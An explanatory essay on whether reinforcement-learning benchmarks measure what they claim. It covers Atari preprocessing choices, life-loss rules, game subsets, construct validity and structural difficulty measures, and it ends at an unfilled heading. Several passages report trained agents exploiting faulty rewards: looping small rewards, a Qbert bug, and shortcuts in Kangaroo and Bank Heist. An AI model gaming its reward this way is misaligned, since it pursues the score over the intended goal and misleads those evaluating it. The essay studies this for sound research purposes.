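# Do reinforcement-learning benchmark environments measure what they claim, and how can their properties be described?

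## What a benchmark environment is and what its score is taken to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a simulated world such as a video game, a robot in a physics engine or a computer with a command line. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent has to learn which actions were right from the rewards alone, and these may arrive long after the decisions that led to them.

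Researchers compare methods for training such agents mainly by the rewards that the trained agents collect in standard environments, because they have few other ways to compare them. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton point out in *Can we hop in general?* (2024) that theorists have proved a good deal about learning under simplifying assumptions, but guarantees are very hard to get when the agent uses a neural network and has a large environment to explore.

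### Policies, returns and the Markov decision process

Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Most benchmark environments divide experience into episodes, each of which starts afresh and runs until the game ends, the robot falls or time runs out. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, and the goal is a policy with the highest expected return. During training, most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours quick solutions (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Published Atari scores leave out the discount, as Castro notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025),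 so they are not quite the quantity that training tries to maximise.

Many methods work by estimating Q-values. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the Q-value of an action in a given state as the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. For example, a corridor might fork, with a reward of 10 at the end of the left branch and 2 at the end of the right. Under a policy that keeps walking, turning left has a Q-value of 10 (ignoring the discount) and turning right has a Q-value of 2. Under a policy that stops after the turn, both are 0. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would not need to plan, since it could take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

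The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Castro writes as a tuple of five parts, ⟨X, A, ρ₀, R, P⟩. X is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. ρ₀ is the probability distribution over the first state of an episode. R gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *x*, and P gives the probability of each possible next state after that action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy that depends only on the current state can therefore be optimal.

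Most of the literature uses "environment" for the whole tuple, but some writers divide it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "environment" only for the states, actions and transitions, and calls the rest (rewards, starting states, the discount and the stopping rule) the "task".

Often the agent does not see the state. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. Many places in the maze may present the same view of a door, and each may call for a different action. This is called partial observability. The partially observable MDP models it by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. A policy that depends only on the current observation is generally no longer optimal, and the agent may have to remember what it saw earlier. Environments differ in whether they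 require memory, and one cannot always tell by looking at them.

### The suites

A suite is a published collection of environments that researchers use together. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents a suite of Atari games, built by wrapping an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that a program could play them. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among the 18 inputs that the joystick and its button allow. The reward is typically the change in the game's score. Bellemare and colleagues sought "general competency", skill across many tasks without tailoring to any of them. They wanted test domains that were varied, similar to problems one might meet in practice, and made by someone other than the experimenter. Commercial games meet at least the last of these criteria. They also proposed tuning a method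 on a handful of games and then evaluating it, ideally only once, on different ones. They used five games for tuning and fifty for evaluation.

Simulated robots come mostly from two suites built on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a single programming interface for a large collection of environments, including MuJoCo robots. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes Gym's maintained successor, also called Gymnasium. One of the robots is Hopper, a torso on a single leg. In the Gym version, it earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and loses a little reward for using large torques. The episode ends as soon as it topples, a rule known as early termination.

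The DeepMind Control Suite also has a Hopper, along with walkers, swimmers and a humanoid. Its benchmark tasks keep every reward between 0 and 1 and always run for 1,000 steps, so all returns lie between 0 and 1,000. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) report in *DeepMind Control Suite* that they found it "surprisingly easy" to produce a task that was far easier or harder than they meant, or that an agent could solve by what they call cheats. People can test an Atari game by playing it, but they can't control a simulated hopper joint by joint. Tassa and colleagues therefore ran several learning agents on every task and revised the design until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved the task in the intended way.

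Most of these environments test the agent in the same environment it trained in. Brockman and colleagues noted that organisers in supervised learning can hide the correct answers to a test set, but reinforcement learning has no equally simple equivalent. Procgen, a suite of 16 games introduced by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, addresses this problem. An algorithm generates the levels of each game, so researchers can train an agent on 500 levels and test it across the full range. To show why this matters, Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly as an Atari game presents them. The agents became competent on the early levels of most games, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

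*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, a set of simple, flat worlds made of tiles. Each tile is empty or holds a wall, a key, a goal or some other object. The agent has seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done) and a short written mission. In many of the worlds it sees only the area near it, and by default it gets no reward until it completes the mission. Researchers can write a new world in a few lines of code, which makes MiniGrid convenient for varying one thing at a time.

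The newest environments are computer tasks for language-model agents. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe code repositories with failing tests, replicas of travel websites and imitation spreadsheets. The actions are commands, clicks and text. The reward comes from a grader, a program or model that decides whether the work earns it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is typical. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a sealed-off virtual computer, a set of tests that check the result and a worked solution. Developers use such environments for measurement, but far more for training. An employee of one company that builds them estimated that requests for training outnumber those for measurement by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1.

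### What makes an environment a benchmark

Voelcker and colleagues define a benchmark as a software library or dataset together with the community's resources and guidelines for using it in a standard way. They also require performance metrics, fixed beforehand, for ranking algorithms. An environment such as Gym's Hopper becomes a benchmark only when everyone trains on it for a similar number of steps and reports the same quantity.

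Brockman and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a method. Final performance is the average reward per episode once learning is over, and sample complexity is the amount of experience the method needs to reach that performance. They wanted more weight on sample complexity, because anyone with enough computing power can get a better final score.

Voelcker and colleagues contrast benchmarking with using a simulator to solve a specific engineering problem. An engineer who needs a controller for a particular robot may build a simulator of that robot, check it carefully against the real machine, and tune a learning algorithm until it produces a controller that works. It doesn't matter whether the algorithm would work on any other robot. In benchmarking, the algorithm matters more than the policy it produces. Hardly anyone needs a program that plays Atari games, for example. Researchers use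 the games as stand-ins for problems that are harder to specify, and they mostly discard the trained policies after scoring them.

This is also why a simulator can be perfectly good for engineering and poor as a benchmark. The engineer's simulator has to resemble one machine, and one can check that. A benchmark has to represent a class of problems, and for the common suites nobody has written down what the class is. Voelcker and colleagues settle for a minimal requirement: an algorithm that does well on a benchmark environment should also do well on others with similar objectives. (They go on to test this with the two Hoppers.)

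*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for a more modest use of benchmarks, as sanity checks on new algorithms. A benchmark in the original sense is a point of reference, an environment where previous results have made it well understood what performance is possible. Once researchers compete for ever smaller gains on it, they begin to fit their methods to the benchmark.

### Two claims that rest on one score

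People use benchmark scores to support two different claims, often without saying which. One is that the method would also learn well elsewhere. Castro formally describes a method as a process that takes in an MDP and outputs a policy, and papers rank such processes on standard benchmarks, implying that the stronger one will transfer to other problems of interest. The other claim is that the trained agent, the particular policy the method produced, has the ability the environment is named for, such as hopping, navigating or remembering. Cobbe and colleagues addressed this second claim when they asked, for each Atari game, whether agents learn a relevant skill or roughly memorise particular trajectories.

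The claim about the method and the claim about the agent need different evidence. Checking the first requires running the method again from scratch in a new environment, while checking the second requires keeping the trained policy fixed and changing the situation around it.

An invented example shows how a score can fail to measure what it is taken to show. Suppose a laboratory publishes an environment called Signpost as a test of memory. The agent starts in front of a sign that is red or blue at random, walks down a straight corridor ten cells long and comes to a fork, from which it can no longer see the sign. Red means left and blue means right, and only the correct branch holds a reward. An agent trained with a new method collects the reward in 98 out of 100 episodes, while one trained with an older method collects it in 12.

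Now suppose the programmer accidentally gave the floor at the fork a faint tint of the sign's colour. The agent can get the answer from the floor and doesn't need memory, so the claim about the agent is false. This isn't evidence against the method, which may well still beat its rival in many other environments.

Or suppose there is no tint, and the agent really does remember the colour as it moves down the corridor. But the new method explores by repeating each action ten times in a row. In a straight corridor of ten cells, this takes the agent directly to the fork, while an agent using the older method wanders near the start and rarely finds any reward to learn from. The results table again shows 98 against 12, but the advantage may vanish or even reverse if the corridor bends every three cells. The claim about the method is false even though the agent remembers the colour.

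Papers on language-model agents often openly use a single score to support claims about both a method and the model it produces. Pi and colleagues further trained a model with 32 billion parameters, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4 to 27.4 per cent. They offer the rise as evidence that their recipe for training data works and that the resulting model is more capable at a terminal.

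### Construct validity

The issue in Signpost is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Formal ways of assessing it come from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things such as personality that nobody can verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks as a chain in which a designer starts with a phenomenon, turns it into a task, scores the task with a metric and uses the score to support a claim. Each link can fail separately. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is answering the problems and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity,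 and even fairly slight evidence could count. The review did not cover suites like Atari or MuJoCo, but there is little reason to expect better there, because Voelcker and colleagues find that discussion of construct validity is mostly absent from reinforcement learning.

Construct validity requires what *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) calls internal validity, meaning that the result comes from the factor under study and not from a confounding factor. The tinted floor in Signpost is a confounding factor, and the length of the corridor is another for the claim about the method.

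Scores alone cannot rule out such factors. One also has to know what the environment contains, what the agent can see in it and which behaviours earn reward. Bellemare and colleagues found a small example in their first experiments. In Tennis and two other Atari games, none of their learning agents beat a baseline that took no action, because an agent that in effect does not play never loses a point. A score near zero in Tennis is therefore no sign of moderate skill, but a reader who does not know how the game gives reward could easily mistake it for one.

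The minimal requirement that Voelcker and colleagues propose also depends on a description of each environment's properties. If a method succeeds in one environment and fails in another, a defender of the benchmark can reply that the two were not similar. Checking that reply requires comparing the environments' properties without relying on the scores. Common descriptions, such as "legged robot" or "visual observations", are intuitive labels, and Voelcker and colleagues doubt that they group environments in any way that matters for learning. Luo and colleagues, after sorting through more than 2,000 papers, complain that researchers often pick environments for their popularity and that it remains unclear which properties of a task drive the abilities agents acquire.

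There are four broad views about what to do. Castro would keep the established suites, including Atari, and have researchers state exactly how each one maps onto an MDP. Others want to use an environment's structure to compute how hard it should be to learn, and Voelcker and colleagues cite one such measure, the effective horizon, as a good example of what the field lacks. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead favours building small new environments, each designed to test one ability with as few confounding factors as possible. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that rigorous benchmarking often requires more computation than researchers have available, and that the field should supplement benchmark scores with another kind of experiment.

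## The case for keeping the established suites and specifying them exactly

Castro argues that Atari games can still teach researchers how learning methods behave after the scores have stopped being interesting, as long as each paper states exactly which decision problem its code implements. Judged by scores alone, Atari is close to finished as a benchmark. The method in *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent on one game in under 12 hours on a desktop PC, and its agents equal or beat the human reference score in 52 of 60 games. Castro accepts that further gains are hard to achieve and that this pushes researchers towards newer suites where improvements are easier to show.

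### What an old suite still offers

Clark and colleagues themselves give a good example of what one can learn from a saturated game. They removed the many components of their method one at a time and measured how the weakened agents played Phoenix, a shooting game in which the player has to dodge many projectiles. One component, Munchausen, adds to the learning target a term that depends on how probable the chosen action was under the policy. Without it, the average gap between the two highest Q-values fell from 0.282 to 0.055, and the agent's preferred action changed on 48 per cent of steps, up from 37 per cent. The score dropped from about 330,000 to 184,000. A reader could learn little about other environments from the drop alone, but its likely cause may apply elsewhere. When Q-values are that close, small errors can change the chosen action, which could matter in any task that needs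 precise control.

Castro gives three more reasons for keeping the games. Researchers and reviewers know them well, which makes new results easier to criticise. The sixty or so games in common use differ in difficulty, how often they give reward, how much happens on the screen and how the game responds. They are also easy to extend. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) adds continuous joystick movements to the same emulator, so researchers can compare continuous-control and discrete-action methods in the same games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 games from scratch to run on graphics processors. Training on 100 million steps then takes under an hour, and anyone can edit the rules.

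The suite is not saturated for some kinds of agent. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply with a short list of actions, on 20 of the games. For 16 of these games, it also included agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, one per game, and these agents ranked first in 14. The models they beat included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

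*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) calls the Atari games "free of experimenter's bias" because an independent party developed them. A researcher who designs both a method and its test may unintentionally build a test that suits the method. The games' developers were trying to entertain customers and had no learning algorithm to promote. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) points out that games made for people also come with some assurance that a solution exists and that a player can learn it, however hard the games are for a machine.

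Independent design protects against environments built to make a method look good, but offers much less protection against faulty reward functions, which reward an agent for something other than the intended behaviour. Castro expects it to help avoid these too, which seems too hopeful. Machado and colleagues note that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human player would regard as the goal. In Qbert, a perfectly timed sequence of actions can exploit a bug. Scoring rules written for people can rely on the player also wanting to see the next level, but an agent trained only on points has no such motive.

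It also covers only the game on the cartridge. Researchers still choose which games to use and write the software that connects the game to the agent.

### From the cartridge to a decision problem

Castro goes through the parts of an MDP and finds that the obvious way to read an Atari game as one fails for nearly all of them. That reading takes the screen as the state, the joystick positions as the actions and the emulator as the transition function.

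With a frame skip of 4, the usual setting, the emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames, and the software combines the last two by keeping the higher value of each pixel. It does so because the console often drew an object only on every other frame, and the slow fade of 1970s television screens hid the flicker. The software then converts the result to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three previous images to form the agent's observation. If an agent picks an action after frame 12, the emulator applies it during frames 13 to 16, and the agent next receives four images, made from frames 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 11 and 12, and 15 and 16. It never sees the frames in between. At 60 frames a second, the stack covers about a quarter of a second.

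These steps exist because a single screen doesn't show the full state of the game. One image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Stacking mostly solves that problem, but it doesn't recover information that stays off the screen for longer, such as the hidden counters that determine when an enemy reappears. Castro concludes that Atari is a partially observable MDP, in which the images are observations and the preprocessing helps the agent cope with what they leave out. One could restore the Markov property by treating the entire history of images and actions as the state. The researchers who introduced DQN (the deep Q-network, an influential method for learning Q-values from pixels) did this in their theory in 2015, but their agent received only the stack.

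Some researchers give the agent more memory. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and very rare rewards, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the agent a fifth image during one phase of training, which shows the moment it last received a reward. The extra image makes the memory problem easier, but papers with and without it would list the same game in their results.

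The actions vary too. By default, most libraries offer only the joystick inputs that have distinct effects in a given game (8 of the 18 in Phoenix), so the agent does not have to learn that the others are redundant. Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle, a dial that turned smoothly, which the Arcade Learning Environment reduces to a few discrete moves.

The console has no source of randomness, so every episode would begin identically. The usual remedy is to start with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent does nothing. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway and leaves every game deterministic after the start. (They proposed sticky actions, now the default in the Arcade Learning Environment, for this reason.)

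During training, most software clips each reward to between −1 and 1. Points differ so much between games that a learning rate suited to one might fail in another, and clipping allows the same rate to be used for all of them. But clipping also makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 identical to the agent. If the agent has time to hit either ten targets worth 1 point each or one target worth 1,000, the clipped rewards total 10 for the small targets and 1 for the large one. The published score would be 10 for the small targets and 1,000 for the large one, so an agent that has learned to maximise its clipped rewards may still score badly.

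### The loss of a life

Many games give the player several lives. In the original DQN experiments, a training episode ended whenever the agent lost a life, but an evaluation episode ran to the end of the game. Under this training rule, the agent learns as if no reward follows the loss of a life, which discourages dying. The rule can also change which action is best. Suppose a risky move earns 5 points and costs a life, and the agent then earns another 20 with its remaining lives. A cautious move leads to 8 points before the current life ends and 15 afterwards. Ignoring the discount, the risky move is better if the episode lasts the whole game (25 points against 23), but the cautious move is better if the episode ends with the life (8 against 5).

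Machado and colleagues advised against using lives this way, partly because it gives the agent game-specific information and partly because earlier work had found that it could harm performance. Practice still varies nearly a decade later. Castro found that Gymnasium and another library, Dopamine, leave the option off by default, while StableBaselines3 and CleanRL turn it on. A researcher who accepts a library's default is therefore choosing one of two decision problems, perhaps without knowing it.

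Recent papers are split in the same way. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) ends training episodes at a lost life and calls this the "standard Atari convention". *ANO* (2026) also ends training episodes at a lost life, but counts returns only once all lives are lost. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode at a lost life only for the part of the agent that estimates future task reward. That paper also gives its frame skip, random starts, clipping, episode limit and sticky-action probability in a few lines, so the detail Castro asks for need not take much space.

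Clark and colleagues tested a version in which the game continues after a lost life but the learning algorithm receives a signal that the episode has ended. They compared agents with and without this signal on three games and concluded that results with it cannot validly be compared with results without it.

### How much the settings matter

To test how much these choices affect results, Castro trained DQN on five games (Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Qbert), with five random seeds for each configuration. One experiment varied the numbers of skipped and stacked frames, another switched between the reduced and full action sets, and a third turned the life-loss option on and off. Each of these could change the learning curves considerably, even though the algorithm stayed the same. If two papers differ in such a setting, a gap between their scores may have nothing to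 do with their methods.

Castro also takes the sensitivity to stacking and skipping as evidence that Atari is partially observable, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

A longer skip also makes every action last longer, which changes how an untrained agent explores, as repeating actions carried the agent down the corridor in the Signpost example. That would affect learning even if the agent could see the full state. Pong shows more directly, without a training run, that a single image can leave out part of the state, because one image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

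### Which games, and how to add them up

Training on all 57 or 60 games takes a lot of compute, so many papers use a subset, and the subset varies between papers. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) alone uses 20 games for most experiments, 26 for others and the full 60 for a few.

Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later method that adds six improvements to it, on several subsets of games with five seeds each. Castro normalised the scores so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, then averaged the middle half of the results. Which method scored higher depended on the subset. In the single-game scores that Clark and colleagues tabulate, Rainbow leads in Asterix, by 16,547 to 2,803, but DQN leads in Atlantis, by 843,372 to 791,393, and in Carnival, by 5,111 to 4,523. DQN would therefore rank first on a subset with enough games like Atlantis and Carnival.

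The problem extends beyond this pair. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) takes published results for eight agents on 57 games and computes the ranking that best agrees with the games overall. In 15 of the games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents are ordered differently than in this consensus ranking.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for small subsets of games that preserve the ranking of algorithms. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched every set of five games for the one whose scores best predicted an algorithm's median over the 57 games. The best set, Atari-5, consists of the five games that Castro later used. Its estimates are typically off by about 10 per cent, and it takes less than a tenth of the computation of a full run. Atari-10 adds five more games and has an error of about 7 per cent. The seven games in the first DQN paper give an error of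 39 per cent, which is worse than using the single game Name This Game.

The calculation is a weighted sum on a logarithmic scale. For each game *i*, one computes a normalised score

Zᵢ = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random),

sets any negative value to zero, and then takes

f = Σ cᵢ log₁₀(1 + Zᵢ), with an estimated median of 10^f − 1.

The weights cᵢ come from the regression. For a three-game version, Atari-3, *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) lists them as 0.3706 for Battle Zone, 0.5133 for Name This Game and 0.1015 for Phoenix. An agent that matches the human score in all three gets an estimate of about 93 per cent of human level. Doubling its normalised score in Name This Game raises the estimate to about 133 per cent, while doubling it in Phoenix raises it only to about 100 per cent. The weights reflect how well each game predicted the median among past algorithms, not how much skill the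 game requires.

Aitchison and colleagues prove that no subset of games can always preserve the order of algorithms. If two algorithms differ only in their score on a game outside the subset, one is better, but their subset scores are equal. Non-negative weights give a weaker guarantee: an algorithm that is at least as good on every game never gets the lower subset score. This guarantee does not apply to rivals such as DQN and Rainbow, because each does better on some games. When Aitchison and colleagues applied Atari-5 to a paper outside their data, it reversed the order of two of the four methods. The true medians of those two were 109 and 129, but Atari-5 gave 96 and 95.

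The subsets also predict badly for games where rewards are hard to find, and they may fit new methods less well than old ones. Clark and colleagues found that the true median of their method differed significantly from the Atari-5 prediction. Castro's own reservation is that such subsets are still used to compress performance into one number. They reduce the computation a leaderboard needs, which helps small laboratories, but they don't show why a method does well on one game and badly on another.

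### What Castro asks papers to report

The first reporting rule concerns the discount. Castro wants papers to report the training and evaluation discounts separately, and to use the same evaluation discount for every method compared. For Atari, the evaluation discount is normally 1, meaning no discount. The training discount can matter a good deal. Clark and colleagues raised theirs from the customary 0.99 to 0.997 because at high levels of play a lower discount changes which policy is optimal. A reward 500 steps away, or about 33 seconds of play, keeps 0.7 per cent of its value at 0.99 and 22 per cent at 0.997.

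Papers should also state the length of training and relate it to their research question. The traditional length is 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, while a popular test of fast learning allows 400,000 frames, under two hours. Castro cites work in which the ranking of algorithms changed with the length of the experiment. Papers should also make clear whether they are counting frames or steps, since 200 million frames is only 50 million steps with a frame skip of 4. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) compares 10 million steps of its method with baselines trained for 50 million. It describes this as a fifth of the decisions at a similar number of raw frames, so each decision must have covered far more than the usual four frames. From the step counts alone, a reader would think that the method had played much less of the game.

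The limit on episode length also affects which skill a game tests, even when the game's name and rules stay the same. Aitchison and colleagues observe that in Demon Attack a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, and a long one rewards staying alive.

Castro also recommends returning to separate games for tuning and testing, a practice that Bellemare and colleagues originally proposed but that has become less common. Without this separation, researchers can adjust a method to suit the games used to evaluate it. Aitchison and colleagues recommend that researchers who use Atari-5 tune on three other games: Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge.

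Finally, Castro wants researchers to focus less on averages and more on individual games, asking where a method gains, what those games have in common and whether earlier work found the same pattern. An average can hide the results of a game like Skiing. Aitchison and colleagues found that algorithms with high scores in Alien or Ms. Pacman tend to do worse in Skiing, with correlations of about −0.5. In Skiing the agent receives its entire score at the end of the run, and it can easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missed flags. A researcher testing whether a method can handle late rewards would learn more from Skiing than from the median score across all 57 games.

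### Does a specification show what a game measures?

Following all of this advice would make Atari results far easier to repeat and compare, but it might not show what the games measure. In one sense every Atari game already has a complete specification, since the program on the cartridge, together with the emulator and its settings, determines everything that can happen. Those programs always contained the loops of small rewards, but nobody could tell from the code which of the many ways of scoring points a trained agent would settle on.

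The work on *JAXtari* comes close to a direct test of this approach. Delfosse and colleagues checked their rewritten games by having a language model extract a written specification from the original manuals and documentation, covering actions, object movement, collisions and rewards. A second model compared the new code with this specification, and people then played the original and rewritten games side by side. The copies are not exact, and a policy trained on one version does not transfer directly to the other. But agents trained from pixels learned at similar rates in both, and they found the same shortcuts in games such as Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The specification was good enough to reproduce the shortcuts but did not label them as shortcuts. To expose such shortcuts, Delfosse and colleagues change a game's rules or appearance after training and measure the change in score.

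Disclosure also does not settle whether a technique is useful outside the simulator. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White argue in a 2026 position paper that researchers pursuing high scores may adopt solutions that only make sense for solving a simulator, even though they meant the simulator to stand in for learning in deployment. Even if a paper describes such a solution in full, readers may still misunderstand what the solution achieved.

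Exact specification makes results repeatable, and it also rules out some interpretations before anyone trains an agent. If rewards are clipped, the agent has not learned to maximise the published score. If an episode ends when the agent loses a life, the task may call for more caution than the full game does. Fu and colleagues reasoned this way when they designed their benchmark. They saw that if play continues until the game is over, an instruction about staying alive can change both the length of the episode and the reward, so the score mixes strategy with the visual reasoning they wanted to test. They therefore gave every model exactly 30 seconds, restarting the game if it ended early. For one model, the standard deviation between runs fell from 36.3 to 13.7 in Demon Attack and from 106.6 to 86.6 in Phoenix.

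Fu and colleagues then checked whether scores on each game distinguished the models. They compared the best model with random play, the top quarter of models with the bottom quarter, and the differences between models with the variation between runs. Eighteen of the 20 games passed at least two of these checks. This establishes that the scores reflect real differences between the models, but not which ability the differences come from. To find that out, they had to write separate questions about frames taken from actual play. Depending on the model, accuracy ranged from 61 to 100 per cent on questions about what was visible in a frame, and from 47 to 74 per cent on questions about which way things were moving.

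## The case for computing difficulty from an environment's structure

A game's exact specification determines how hard the game is to learn, but nobody can tell the difficulty just by reading it. Some researchers want to use an environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards to calculate how much experience a learner should need.

Researchers mostly guess how difficult an environment is. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) notes that when a suite contains large environments, its designers choose them from experience alone, which does not guarantee that the suite covers a wide range of difficulty. Computing difficulty from an environment's structure would help designers check that range, and would let researchers compare two environments without relying on agents' scores.

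Difficulty also depends on the learner. An environment where random exploration almost never succeeds may be easy for an algorithm that explores systematically. Every measure of difficulty therefore assumes some kind of learner, explicitly or implicitly, and much of the disagreement between measures arises because they assume different ones.

### Reaching states and estimating values

Theorists have developed many difficulty measures for environments small enough to list every state in a table. Conserva and Rauber divide what these measures capture into visitation complexity, which is the difficulty of visiting all the states, and estimation complexity, which is the difficulty of working out a good policy from the samples collected.

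The diameter measures visitation complexity:

D = max over pairs s₁ ≠ s₂ of [ min over policies π of T^π(s₁ → s₂) ],

where T^π(s₁ → s₂) is the expected number of steps from s₁ to s₂ under policy π. For each pair of states, one finds the policy that makes the trip fastest. The diameter is the length of the longest of these fastest trips. In a corridor of ten cells where the agent can step left or right, it is 9. If the environment leaves the agent where it is half the time, each move takes two steps on average and the diameter is 18. If it does so nine times in ten, the diameter is 90.

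Conserva and Rauber treat each combination of a state and a time step as a separate state in environments with fixed-length episodes. An agent at step 8 has to wait for the next episode to reach a state at step 3, so the diameter can be longer than an episode.

The diameter does not depend on the rewards, so the corridor has a diameter of 9 whether the reward lies next to the starting cell or at the far end. The diameter also depends on only one pair of states, which may lie in a part of the environment that a good policy never enters.

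Measures of estimation complexity start from values. Write V*(s) for the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, and Q*(s,a) for the Q-value of action a in s under that policy. The suboptimality gap is

Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a),

the return an agent loses by taking a once. The corresponding difficulty measure is the sum of 1/Δ(s,a) over all state-action pairs with a gap above zero. At a fork with a reward of 10 on the left and 2 on the right, the gap for turning right is 8, which adds 1/8 to the sum. If the right branch pays 9.9, the gap is 0.1 and adds 10. The agent then needs much more precise estimates to tell which branch is better.

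This sum doesn't reflect how hard the fork is to reach or how noisy the rewards are. If the left branch gave a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, instead of always 10, the gap would still be 8, but one visit to each branch would no longer be enough to show which is better. Conserva and Rauber point out that almost every value-based measure has this defect.

A more awkward problem is that the sum overstates the difficulty of small gaps when a near-optimal policy is good enough. The fork with rewards of 10 and 9.9 counts as 80 times harder than the fork with 10 and 2, but an agent that chooses wrongly there loses only 0.1. If the aim is a policy within 1 of the best, that fork poses no difficulty. Conserva and Rauber therefore expect that, in many cases, a learner will need less experience to find a near-optimal policy as the sum rises. The measure suits a learner that must find the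 best action in every state, which few applications require.

Another value-based measure, the environmental value norm, measures how much chance affects the value of the agent's next state. For each state and action, the standard deviation of V* is computed over the possible next states, and the norm is the largest of these. For example, an action that leads with equal odds to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 gives a standard deviation of 5. The norm is zero in a deterministic environment because every action has a single outcome, so it cannot distinguish one Atari game from another unless the researcher adds sticky actions or some other source of randomness.

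### How Colosseum selects environments

Conserva and Rauber built Colosseum, a software package that calculates the diameter, the sum of reciprocal gaps and the environmental value norm. It contains eight families of small environments, including several MiniGrid worlds and Taxi, a standard grid problem. Researchers can adjust each family's parameters, such as environment size, the probability that a random action replaces the agent's choice and the probability that the agent stays where it is.

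The package includes a benchmark with four settings. The agent acts either in episodes or in one unbroken run, and it either eventually visits every state under any policy or needs a suitable policy to do so. For each setting, Conserva and Rauber picked 20 environments that differ as much as possible in diameter, which stands in for visitation complexity, and value norm, which stands in for estimation complexity. A method probably explores badly if it fails only where the diameter is large, and probably copes badly with noise if it fails only where the value norm is large.

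They also varied one parameter at a time in an empty MiniGrid world and compared the measures with the regret of a near-optimal learning algorithm tuned to each version. Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with following the best policy throughout. As random actions replaced more of the agent's choices, the diameter rose more sharply than the regret, because deliberate movement became harder while the values became easier to estimate. The value norm fell. When they enlarged the grid, the diameter rose roughly in line with the number of states, but the regret grew faster. None of the three measures followed the regret in every test.

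The selection produced varied challenges, even within a family. Three worlds from the SimpleGrid family would all be labelled "grid world" in a paper, but UCRL2, an algorithm that explores systematically, had a normalised regret (0 means no reward lost) of 0.01 in two of them and 0.70 in the third.

Conserva and Rauber propose a standard for future measures, which they call completeness. A measure is complete for a class of environments if, for any two of them, a near-optimal algorithm needs more experience in the one with the higher value. One can also define completeness using regret instead of experience. They discuss one candidate, the gap-visitation complexity, which gives most weight to states that are hard to reach and where it is also hard to choose a good action. It applies only to episodes of fixed length, and nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

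Simpler measures also require a lot of computation. Conserva and Rauber report that the number of operations needed to compute the diameter grows with the number of states to the power 3.5. That is about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per action for 1,000 states and 10²¹ for a million. Deterministic environments allow faster methods, but these still require listing the states, and a simulated robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many.

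### Theory for larger environments

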